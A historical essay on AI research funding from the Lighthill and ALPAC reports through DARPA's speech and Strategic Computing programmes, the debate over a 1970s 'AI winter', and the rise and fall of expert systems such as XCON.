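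Lighthill's explanation of why general methods failed has held up less well. He thought programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. He considered handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and thought a machine could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was very small, such as the ten digits. He blamed the combinatorial explosion for this limit.

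Lighthill's combinatorial explosion was a sound objection to exhaustive search, but he applied it to learning as well. A learning program does not have to examine every combination. It can start with poor guesses and correct them slightly after each example, as TD-Gammon did when it learned backgammon about 20 years after the report. Programs that learn from examples now recognise speech and handwriting and translate between languages.

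### Why the council asked for the report

The survey was less independent than it appeared. Agar found that the SRC had given Lighthill early guidance on its direction. According to Bushell, the council was concerned about British AI's failure to deliver the results that researchers had promised and about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted. Michie and Sutherland used their replies to argue for a PDP-10, because the leading American laboratories wrote their software for it.

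In Communications of the ACM, Haigh goes further, saying the SRC commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Steering Lighthill would not prove that the council had already decided the outcome. In 1972 a panel of its Computing Science Committee had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, so not all of the council's advisers wanted to cut the field.

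Personal conflict at Edinburgh also contributed to the decision to commission the report. Michie disagreed from the start with Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, who had joined him from Cambridge, about the aims of AI. He wanted to find principles for designing intelligent robots, while they were more interested in the mind. Gregory left in 1970, and the others then argued over administrative duties and access to computers. Howe, who took over Gregory's group, writes that the SRC asked Lighthill to review the field after learning of the discord.

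In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill told the council's chairman, John Kingman, that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own work almost ten years later, so the letter is weak evidence of his motives in 1972, but it does suggest that he saw the dispute at Edinburgh as part of the problem.

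Agar's main explanation is that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Research into intelligence for its own sake was therefore unlikely to appeal to him. Before becoming a professor at Cambridge, he had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. He had also delayed a famous 1952 paper on the noise made by moving air for 16 months to rewrite it so that aircraft engine designers would understand it.

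This explains his verdicts better than failed forecasts do. Lighthill counted translation and speech recognition, both in category A, among the field's worst failures, yet he still supported category A. He did say that people had promised even more for category B. But he also thought category B served no practical purpose and belonged to no established science, and he would have objected to that even if researchers had promised little.

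Lighthill's distinction did not describe Michie's laboratory well. In 1969 Michie and Howe set up a company to sell POP-2, a programming language developed there, and Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about such practical work or set it aside. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the SRC in 1964, in which a bridge marked with a question mark linked automation and brain research. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his categories on this map, directly or indirectly.

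Failed forecasts probably made the report more persuasive, especially to council members who could not judge the research themselves. But the request for expensive computers and the quarrel at Edinburgh would have remained even if the forecasts had been more modest. Lighthill's account of chess also doesn't fit the idea that success at games caused hype and then a collapse, since he complained that chess programs had done badly.

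### What changed after 1973

Lighthill made no detailed, costed recommendations, and he removed his comments on particular British projects before publication. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics that lasted a decade and affected America to a lesser extent. Neither says how much funding was lost.

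The reorganisation at Edinburgh is better documented. In 1974 a university committee under Norman Feather recommended keeping AI research, but in a different structure. The university replaced its School of Artificial Intelligence with a single department and moved Michie's work to a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The university had its own reasons for making these changes, because an earlier reorganisation had failed to end the conflict.

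According to Howe, the new department's research over the next ten years was mainly on automated reasoning, models of human thought, children's learning and the theory of computation. His list does not include robotics, in which Edinburgh had been strong. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced a large Japanese computing project in the 1980s. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974 and launched its first joint degree in 1982.

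The department had only four academic staff when British funding recovered in the early 1980s. Howe does not give a comparable number for 1973, so the figure does not show how much the department had shrunk. The evidence supports a loss of confidence in basic AI and a major upheaval at its leading British centre, but it is not enough to calculate a national percentage cut.

### Alvey and the return of money

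In September 1982 the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a British term for programs that apply stored expertise to practical problems. According to the overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report*, the council accepted the findings, which became part of the government's Alvey Programme for advanced information technology.

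In October, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had agreed with most of Lighthill's report nine years earlier but had warned against leaving AI with no support.

The Alvey Programme began in 1983 and funded joint projects between British companies and universities. Howe credits the change in attitude to successful practical uses of AI, especially expert systems. With the new money, his department's academic staff grew from four to 15. From 1984 Alvey also provided major funding over five years for a new speech centre at Edinburgh to demonstrate real-time recognition of continuous speech. Lighthill had considered earlier spending on that goal a waste.

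In a 1986 interview listed by Agar, Lighthill said that AI's development "has been very much as I forecast". He was right that research with clear practical uses would attract support. But he had also predicted that AI would break up as its parts joined other fields, and in 1986 the British government was paying companies and universities to work together on AI.

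## American funding from 1966 to 1980 and the dispute over a first AI winter

The first big cut in American funding was to machine translation, seven years before Lighthill's survey appeared. The government had paid for this research since the 1950s, mainly because its scientists and intelligence analysts wanted to read Russian. In 1964 the three sponsors, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), were hearing conflicting opinions about its prospects. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

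### The ALPAC report

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) judged machine translation by its practical value. The committee accepted that an agency might fund such work because the research was challenging and relevant to its mission, or because it would soon save money or meet a practical need. The sponsors' aims had been mostly practical, so the committee compared the machines with the human translators they were meant to replace.

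The committee found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. All translation in the country, public and private, cost about $22 million a year, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise such a small industry. The Air Force already ran a computer that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, but people had to correct the output, and an average document took 109 days.

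| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force computer, with human correction | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | About $22 |

The comparison makes the computer look less expensive than it was, because its figure leaves out overheads and the cost of the equipment. Leaving the output uncorrected saved money but slowed readers down. In one test, people reading raw machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

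ALPAC did blame a misleading early success, but it came from translation itself, and the main text of the report does not mention games. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program that translated simple, selected sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." The committee printed some of these translations beside extracts from four systems of the mid-1960s, and the older translations were easier to read. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objected that the comparison was unfair, since the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences and the later ones had to translate whatever text they were given. That is a good defence of the later programs, but the same restriction made the demonstration a poor basis for a forecast, much as Bar-Hillel had argued about programs that play a few good opening moves.

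The committee put government spending on machine translation and related work at $19.8 million over about a decade. The Defense Department supplied $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. Hutchins thinks only about $12–13 million reached American translation research, because the committee's total included a British group, a linguistics project in Pennsylvania and the committee's own costs. He also suspects that much of the Air Force's share went to computer equipment.

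ALPAC recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce suggested spending $2.5–3 million a year on it at four or five centres, which was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year. The committee opposed paying for research in the hope of useful translations soon.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about 20 years. But support from the Air Force, the largest sponsor, had become unsteady well before then. It spent $1.5 million in 1959 and only $561,000 in 1962. Its spending jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year its translation computer became fully operational, and fell to $680,000 in 1965. Georgetown's project received no money after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. After the report, Nelson (1967) found only a few American projects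 and wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose". Two continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

### The Mansfield Amendment

The next restriction applied to all military research, not just ARPA's. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, dated 19 November 1969, is usually called the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. It barred the Defense Department from spending money authorised by that act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The act covered only fiscal 1970. Thomas Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, dates the restriction to 1973, four years after Congress passed it.

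Congress soon used softer language. *Public Law 91-441* (1970), passed the following October, required only a "potential relationship" to a military function when the department reimbursed contractors for research they had chosen themselves. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) shows that in 1988 lawmakers added a permanent rule with the same softer wording for defence research projects in general. The 1969 act alone therefore does not support accounts of a strict legal test in force throughout the 1970s.

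Mansfield asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine how the Defense Department had carried out his amendment. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, completed in June 1970, found that the department had issued no detailed criteria and that reviewers had applied the law very differently. The Army, Navy and Air Force examined about 6,600 basic research projects and rejected 434. Only 220 of these were due to receive money that year, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the research budget. The Air Force gave up almost its entire nuclear physics programme. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter.

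ARPA rejected none of its projects. Its director told Congress that he had already reviewed them all for military value in late 1967 and early 1968, so the law mainly required him to write down the reasons. The auditors thought ARPA had interpreted the law broadly. They questioned, among other things, a project worth nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists, which they thought might suit the NSF better.

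The law probably affected how ARPA managed AI research more than how much of it the agency funded. ARPA had previously given large contracts to a few well-connected laboratories without competitive review or a promise of specific results. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1999 history of federal support, reports that ARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", but that the agency began to ask for more interim reports and more tangible results. Lawrence Roberts, who became head of ARPA's computing office in 1969, was partly responsible for this change. He gave AI its own line in the budget, which made AI spending easier for officials and Congress to scrutinise.

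Congress acted during the Vietnam War, amid concern about the military's influence over universities. The auditors found that the services usually rejected a project because a civilian agency should have been paying for it, or because it was too far from any military use. These reasons had little to do with what AI researchers had promised.

### Speech Understanding Research

Roberts was also willing to start expensive AI projects. In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, he launched Speech Understanding Research, a programme to build a computer system that could understand continuous speech. He wanted it to handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisory board instead proposed a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Allen Newell, who in 1957 had helped predict a computer chess champion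 within ten years, was a member of the board and put his name to this lower target.

According to the National Academies, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow. At the end of the first, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-I, and the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. Nobody ever tested a fourth system, which two other contractors had built together. Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out the test details at the start, and people at the agency and in the field argued about how the tests were run. Some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency, by then called DARPA, did not fund the second five years.

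Here a missed target, or at least a disputed one, did contribute to a cut. But the target concerned speech, and the National Academies' account of the decision does not mention games. If anything, the programme suffered from lacking the clear results that chess provided. Its researchers had a numerical goal for vocabulary but no agreed way to decide whether a system had met it. In chess, by contrast, McCarthy did not dispute the result when Levy beat Chess 4.7 in 1978, and sent a cheque. When DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed the tests in advance.

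The cut was also a poor guide to the technology's prospects. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon during the programme, had tried to recognise speech using statistics, such as how likely one word is to follow another, while most of their colleagues relied on rules of English and knowledge of the speaker. In 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, sold a dictation program for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Roberts's goal of a 10,000-word vocabulary was reasonable for 25 years, although he had been far too hopeful about reaching it in five.

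### DARPA's retreat from robotics

One American decision may have a faint link to chess. The National Academies report that Lighthill's survey led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme. The panel included some of the field's leading researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its findings informed George Heilmeier, who later became DARPA's director. The agency then moved money from robotics to research with a defined military mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built the mobile robot Shakey. The National Academies give no figure for the loss.

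Lighthill had cited the weakness of chess programs as evidence against AI, so his argument about chess may have reached Washington along with the rest of his report. But DARPA cut funding for robotics, which he had criticised directly and at greater length.

### Who says there was a winter

The standard account is Wikipedia's *AI winter*, which in January 2021 dated one major winter from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 to 1993. It also listed lesser setbacks, among them the failure of machine translation, DARPA's cuts to university AI research in 1973–74 and the agency's frustration with Carnegie Mellon's work on speech. Singling out Carnegie Mellon is odd, since it built the system that came closest to the goals.

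An article in Technology's Stories gives the version closest to a cycle of hype and collapse, but the dates make it hard to believe. It argues that AI's pioneers had made promises they could not keep, and that when the 1970s began without machines "that think, that learn, that create", ARPA "sobered up" and started to cut. The first quotation comes from Simon and Newell's 1957 speech, which also contained their chess prediction, so if the article is right, a forecast about a game played at least a small part in the cuts. However, ARPA kept all its research projects in the 1970 review, and the next year it began a $15 million programme on speech, one of the hardest problems in the field. Broken promises may well have made later directors less patient, but they did not make the agency more cautious at the start of the decade.

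Specialist histories give different dates for the bad years. Muehlhauser (2016), who compared several of them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that some date the first winter from about 1973, citing reduced DARPA funding and the Lighthill report. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, puts its "dose of reality" in 1966–1973, which ends just before Wikipedia's winter begins. Russell and Norvig also include the collapse of funding for one branch of AI, neural networks, after 1969. The cause was a book published that year by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, which proved mathematically that simple networks could not do certain things.

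Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who had worked on Shakey at SRI, disagreed most directly with the standard account. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he described roughly 1975 to 1985, a period that includes most of the supposed winter, as "boomtimes". He accepted that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had caused difficulties for basic research, but thought the promise of important applications had "sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry".

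### Haigh's case against it

Haigh argues that the 1970s were a decade of steady growth. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. That is growth of about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 per cent after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in 11 of its members belonged to SIGART.

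Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which counts words in a large collection of books. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980, while "cybernetics" and "automata", names for older and related fields, declined. Other evidence also suggests growing interest in AI. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded their own national association in 1979.

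If the field was growing, the memory of a winter needs an explanation. Haigh's is that DARPA's changes hurt most at a few famous laboratories, and that people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. This is plausible but does not fit all the testimony. The retreat from robotics hurt Nilsson's laboratory, but he remembered a boom. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, recalled "explosive growth" there, and said the problems began to look harder a few years later. Haigh also notes that online summaries seem to have done more than scholarly histories to spread the idea of a 1970s winter. If so, the memoirs explain less of the idea's spread.

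### Interest and money

Haigh calls his two sources a first step, and they are much better evidence of interest in AI than of funding. Joining SIGART did not require a grant or even a job in AI, so membership could have tripled even while research budgets shrank. The group's bulletin later described part of the American field as a "diffuse set" of people in other specialities who thought AI might be relevant to them.

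The word counts also may not track funding. In Haigh's own graph, mentions of AI stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, even though ARPA was spending generously on the field and increased Stanford's allocation in 1965. Mentions could likewise have risen while money was scarce. Books that attack AI count as mentions too, and several appeared in these years. Extending the membership and word counts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, when everyone agrees that funding fell, could test both measures. If they dropped then, their rise in the 1970s would be more convincing.

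The evidence counts heavily against one part of the standard account, the claim that people lost confidence in AI. People were joining the field at a rate of 23 per cent a year, so it had not lost its appeal. But researchers' expectations had changed. Muehlhauser found general agreement among the histories that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. Many turned to programs for specialised work, which attracted new people and new sponsors.

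Haigh's claim about the whole field is compatible with serious funding cuts at the top laboratories. It could even be compatible with a fall in total funding, because the money was so concentrated. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Suppose, with invented figures, that a few large laboratories receive 60 per cent of AI funding and everyone else shares the rest. If the large laboratories lose 30 per cent of their funding and the others gain 20 per cent, total funding falls by 10 per cent, even though most departments are better off. The number of people working in AI could therefore grow while total funding fell.

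The available evidence suggests that funding for the leading universities did not fall so drastically. The National Academies say that money for the top three hardly diminished, but they relied largely on published accounts and interviews with the heads of AI research centres, and made little use of the agencies' own records. Nilsson's remark about sustained funding, as Muehlhauser quotes it, includes no figures.

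Annual figures for AI spending from about 1965 to 1985 would settle most of the dispute. They would need to cover DARPA, the armed services, the NSF, the National Institutes of Health and NASA, and preferably industry. They should list the largest laboratories separately, so that a cut at SRI would be neither hidden in the national total nor mistaken for a national cut. They would also need to account for inflation. American consumer prices rose by more than 80 per cent between 1973 and 1980, so a laboratory whose budget stayed the same in dollars lost nearly half its buying power, and its director might reasonably have remembered that as a cut.

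Haigh cites no such series, and the National Academies' tables of federal spending on AI cover only 1984 to 1988. By 1984 the government was spending $57 million a year on AI outside DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme. This is far more than the $3 million a year that the speech programme had cost, but without figures for the 1970s it is unclear whether spending had climbed steadily or had dipped and recovered. Those figures would be hard to compile because ARPA often paid for AI inside larger contracts. For example, Project MAC, which worked on sharing one computer among many users at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI.

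## Expert systems, Strategic Computing and the collapse of the late 1980s

The AI boom before the funding cuts of the late 1980s grew mainly from expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as diagnosing an infection or checking an order for a computer. Games had little to do with it, but officials and investors made the same kind of inference that others had made from chess and checkers. They saw a few programs each do one expert's job well and concluded that similar programs would soon do many other jobs.

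The leading promoter of expert systems was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had asked Samuel for the game against Nealey two decades earlier. Thomas Haigh describes Feigenbaum's work in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. Feigenbaum's group developed DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill had praised, and later MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. They then separated MYCIN's reasoning software from its medical rules, creating a "shell" into which other people could load rules about other subjects. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional's decisions.

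The shell gave investors a better reason to expect success at new tasks than chess programs did, because the same software could work in several fields. But each field needed its own rules, and collecting them was slow. Knowledge engineers had to interview experts, write rules, test them on known cases and trace each mistake to the rule that caused it.

### How an expert system runs

An expert system stores its knowledge as rules with conditions and actions, and keeps the facts of the current case in a separate working memory. The software finds a rule whose conditions match the facts and carries out its action, which changes the facts. It repeats this until no rule applies. Here is an invented program with three rules for checking computer orders:

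1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
3. If a controller has no place and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, and other parts already fill the cabinet.

| Cycle | Facts that matter | Rule that applies | Action |
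|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk drive, no controller | 1 | Add a controller |
| 2 | Controller has no place, cabinet is full | 2 | Add a second cabinet |
| 3 | Controller has no place, second cabinet has a free slot | 3 | Put the controller in the slot |
| 4 | Controller is in place | None | Stop |

If a clerk wants to know why the order now includes a second cabinet, the program can display rule 2 and the facts that matched it. But if the customer had also ordered a printer, the program would have stopped without connecting it or giving a warning, because it has no rules about printers.

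### XCON and what it cost to maintain

The most famous expert system did this kind of work for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. Customers could choose from hundreds of components for DEC's VAX computers, and often ordered parts that did not work together or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, and DEC had tried and failed to automate the job. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon began work on a rule-based program that he called R1 and DEC called XCON.

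*R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that the program had 772 rules. Of these, 480 dealt with configuring computers, the number later accounts usually give. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 orders of about 90 components each and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott's team corrected the rules, the program configured all 50 orders correctly. That score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new orders, since the team had used the same 50 to find the errors. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* provides better evidence, reporting an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent over 80,000 orders by 1986.

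Unlike a chess program, XCON rarely had to search through alternatives. A typical order took about 800 steps, and on average three rules could follow each rule. A program that had to consider three choices at every step would face up to 3^800 sequences, or about 10^382, far more than Shannon's estimate of 10^120 for chess. XCON avoided this search because its rules nearly always contained enough information to choose an acceptable step the first time. McDermott could write such rules because people already knew how to do the job and could explain their decisions. XCON's success was therefore weak evidence about tasks that people do without being able to explain how, such as recognising the edge of a road.

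DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University gives a figure of $25 million for XCON alone. Either sum would have impressed other companies, but DEC also had to pay people to keep the rules up to date.

Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who took over XCON in 1980 had no expertise in AI, and that none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the system themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually gave new staff a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

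XCON had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Each change could affect other rules. A set of 772 rules has about 298,000 pairs that might interact, and a set of 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but anyone changing a rule has to find the ones that do. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a figure Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an article by members of DEC's team.

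DEC could easily afford this. If each of the 59 cost $150,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, the total would have been about $9 million, well below either estimate of the savings. But DEC was processing tens of thousands of orders. A company with a few hundred would have needed some of the same scarce specialists and saved far less, so other companies could not assume from DEC's success that an expert system would pay for itself.

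Demonstrations did not help investors much either. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst recalls that Teknowledge, one of the main start-ups, usually demonstrated its software with a wine adviser of about 40 rules. At a conference in 1984, a man from United Airlines said that a pricing system the airline had built in-house was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed the man had misspoken, and United did not let anyone discuss the system in public again for a long time. If the claim was true, investors were seeing toy examples and hearing little about one of the most valuable systems.

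### What governments and investors paid for

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort costing about $400 million to build computers that could reason and communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless their government invested heavily in expert systems. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain responded to the Japanese project with a research programme called Alvey, and the European Community with one called ESPRIT. Much of this spending therefore depended on an untested forecast that the Japanese project would succeed.

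The American military responded with DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan to spend about $600 million over five years. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the programme eventually lasted ten years and cost a billion dollars. DARPA chose three main applications: a vehicle that could drive itself up to 50 kilometres across country on reconnaissance, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group plan a battle. Officials picked them partly because they would interest the armed services, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

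DARPA cited a recent failure to argue that the military needed expert systems. Four aircraft had approached a computer-controlled radar together, then split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the centre of the group until it had lost all of them. Programmers at home needed several days to write, test and deliver a fix. DARPA argued that people could quickly change an expert system's knowledge when an enemy changed tactics. This was possible in principle, but DEC's experience suggests that doing it safely would have required trained staff, even in peacetime.

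DARPA estimated what the applications would require by "scaling up from laboratory experiments":

| Requirement | Existing systems | DARPA's estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for steering the vehicle | 2,000 on average | 6,500 | About 3 times |
| Rules applied per second for steering | 50–100 | 7,000 | 70–140 times |
| Instructions per second for the vehicle's vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion | 250–3,300 times |
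| Rules for the battle planner | 2,000 on average | 20,000 | 10 times |

If computer speed doubled every two years, the increase needed for vision would take 16 to 23 years. DARPA hoped to reach that speed much sooner by building machines with many processors working at once. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

These estimates covered speed and the number of rules, which DARPA could calculate, but they could not show whether anyone knew the right 20,000 rules for fighting a naval battle, or whether rules were a good way to interpret a picture of a road. According to Haigh, the programme assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as the hardware improved. DARPA recognised part of this risk, and chose realistic applications partly to find out whether performance would change unexpectedly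 at full scale.

Private investors were also spending heavily. Peter Hart, who had helped build the robot Shakey and later co-founded an expert system company, recalled that new firms seemed to appear every week. Two companies from MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with special processors for Lisp, the main programming language of American AI. These workstations ran Lisp with better performance for the money than other computers did. They lost that advantage when the steady improvement in chips, which also helped chess programs, made ordinary workstations fast and cheap enough to compete. Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

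### EURISKO and the path to Cyc

One prominent project of the boom did have roots in a game. Douglas Lenat of Stanford wrote EURISKO, a program that searched for useful new ideas and for better heuristics to guide its own search. In 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a naval wargame set in space. Players followed about 200 pages of rules to design fleets within a fixed budget, then pitted them against each other. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the results to improve the designs.

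*Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes an account by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which the other players laughed at the strange-looking fleet and then lost to it in every round. Lenat pointed out that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. According to Hobby Pages (2025), the fleet consisted mostly of large numbers of small, heavily armoured ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fast, unarmoured fleet. They then asked him not to take part in 1983.

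Two wins under different rules are better evidence of skill than Samuel's single win over Nealey, but the program doesn't deserve all the credit. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of it, because he had gone through EURISKO's results and guided its search. The 1981 runner-up had also brought a large fleet of small armoured ships, and Hobby Pages judges that it would have beaten all the conventional fleets. At least one other entrant had therefore found much the same weakness in the rules. EURISKO also needed exact rules and a simulator to test its designs, and few problems outside games have either.

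Lenat had noticed that his discovery programs began well but stalled once they had used up the heuristics he had given them, so he did not take the wins as a sign that EURISKO could soon do everything else. He concluded that the programs lacked the everyday knowledge that people use to find new ideas. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years.

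The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium of American companies formed to compete with Japan, sponsored Cyc. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from it, but those figures probably describe the whole consortium. With 400 people, Lenat would have completed his 2,000 person-years of work in five years, and a later estimate for the entire life of Cyc is about 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

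Cyc now contains about 30 million rules, but it never learned to teach itself as Lenat had hoped. Haigh thinks one reason is that nobody could build a single consistent store of so much knowledge. Lenat's estimate of the labour was close, but he was wrong about what it would achieve. He had avoided a careless inference from the wargame but made another forecast with even less evidence behind it, since no program had yet learned to read by first acquiring a large stock of facts.

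### The 1984 panel and the AI winter

At the American AI society's annual conference in Austin, Texas, in 1984, a panel discussed whether the boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, and the speakers included John McDermott, who had written XCON. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), contains an early use of the term "AI winter". Drew McDermott said some people already used the name, which recalled the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

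He described a worst case for 1989, then five years away. The companies he named included Texas Instruments, an electronics firm, and Schlumberger, which served the oil industry.

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | Mostly came true. The vehicle did drive itself slowly along roads, but DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987 and later turned to high-performance computing. |
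| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | Half true. The project ended in 1992 with little commercial success, but the government started another computing programme. |
| Every start-up fails | Exaggerated. The market collapsed and new funding stopped, but some firms lasted into the 1990s. |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | True of many companies, but not all. DEC still had 59 people maintaining expert systems in 1989. |
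| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | False. Grants became harder to get, but research continued. |
| Researchers hurriedly rename their projects | Came true, and had already begun in 1984. |

At the panel, a man in the audience said that his group, at one of America's 50 largest companies, was trying to drop the term "AI" and had started calling expert systems "knowledge systems". Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, that companies in the 1990s sold much the same rule-based software under the name "business logic".

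Drew McDermott deserves credit for seeing what could go wrong, but he did not predict this winter. He told the audience that neither the worst case nor "even a milder version of it" was very likely, and a milder version is roughly what followed. Anyone who had relied on his judgement of the odds would have been unprepared.

The other speakers disagreed about whether disappointment would make the field lose its funding. John McDermott thought disappointed customers would become better informed instead of angry. He was probably right about many of them, but better-informed customers could still stop buying. Roger Schank of Yale worried that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to fail to produce results and executives to then complain to senior defence officials. Haigh's account supports Schank's worry about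 skills but contains no mention of such complaints.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the reasoning behind the boom more directly. He said people were looking at a few systems and assuming that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or faster computers. This was the first-step fallacy, which Bar-Hillel had described using chess as the example. Yet Chandrasekaran expected AI to justify its funding, and thought an "AI dusk" more likely than a winter.

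Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail, but he thought government funding would continue and probably grow. When someone asked about the speech programme that DARPA had dropped in the 1970s, he said he had not been there but had heard that the agency gave it up for newer interests while keeping most of its AI work. He put the chances of that happening again at "nil", but within a few years DARPA had moved on from Strategic Computing in much the same way.

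### Why the boom ended

Haigh thinks the market for expert systems failed mainly because most companies could not develop the skills to use them. Companies had bought the software to reduce their dependence on experts, but then had to hire more experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists made them expensive. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. These also came out of university and industrial research, and start-ups sold them to companies at about the same time. Yet relational databases became standard business software, and Oracle, which sold them, grew into one of the world's most successful companies. Bold promises and academic founders therefore do not fully explain why expert systems failed.

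The decline of Strategic Computing also had other causes. Its speech recognition work went well, but most of its AI projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz became head of DARPA's computing office. An encyclopedia article, *Strategic Computing Initiative*, reports that he wanted the agency to "surf" on the most promising technologies and did not believe AI was "the next wave". DARPA abandoned the autonomous vehicle within weeks of his arrival. The timing suggests that the change of leadership mattered, although the vehicle's weak results would have made it easy for anyone in his position to cancel.

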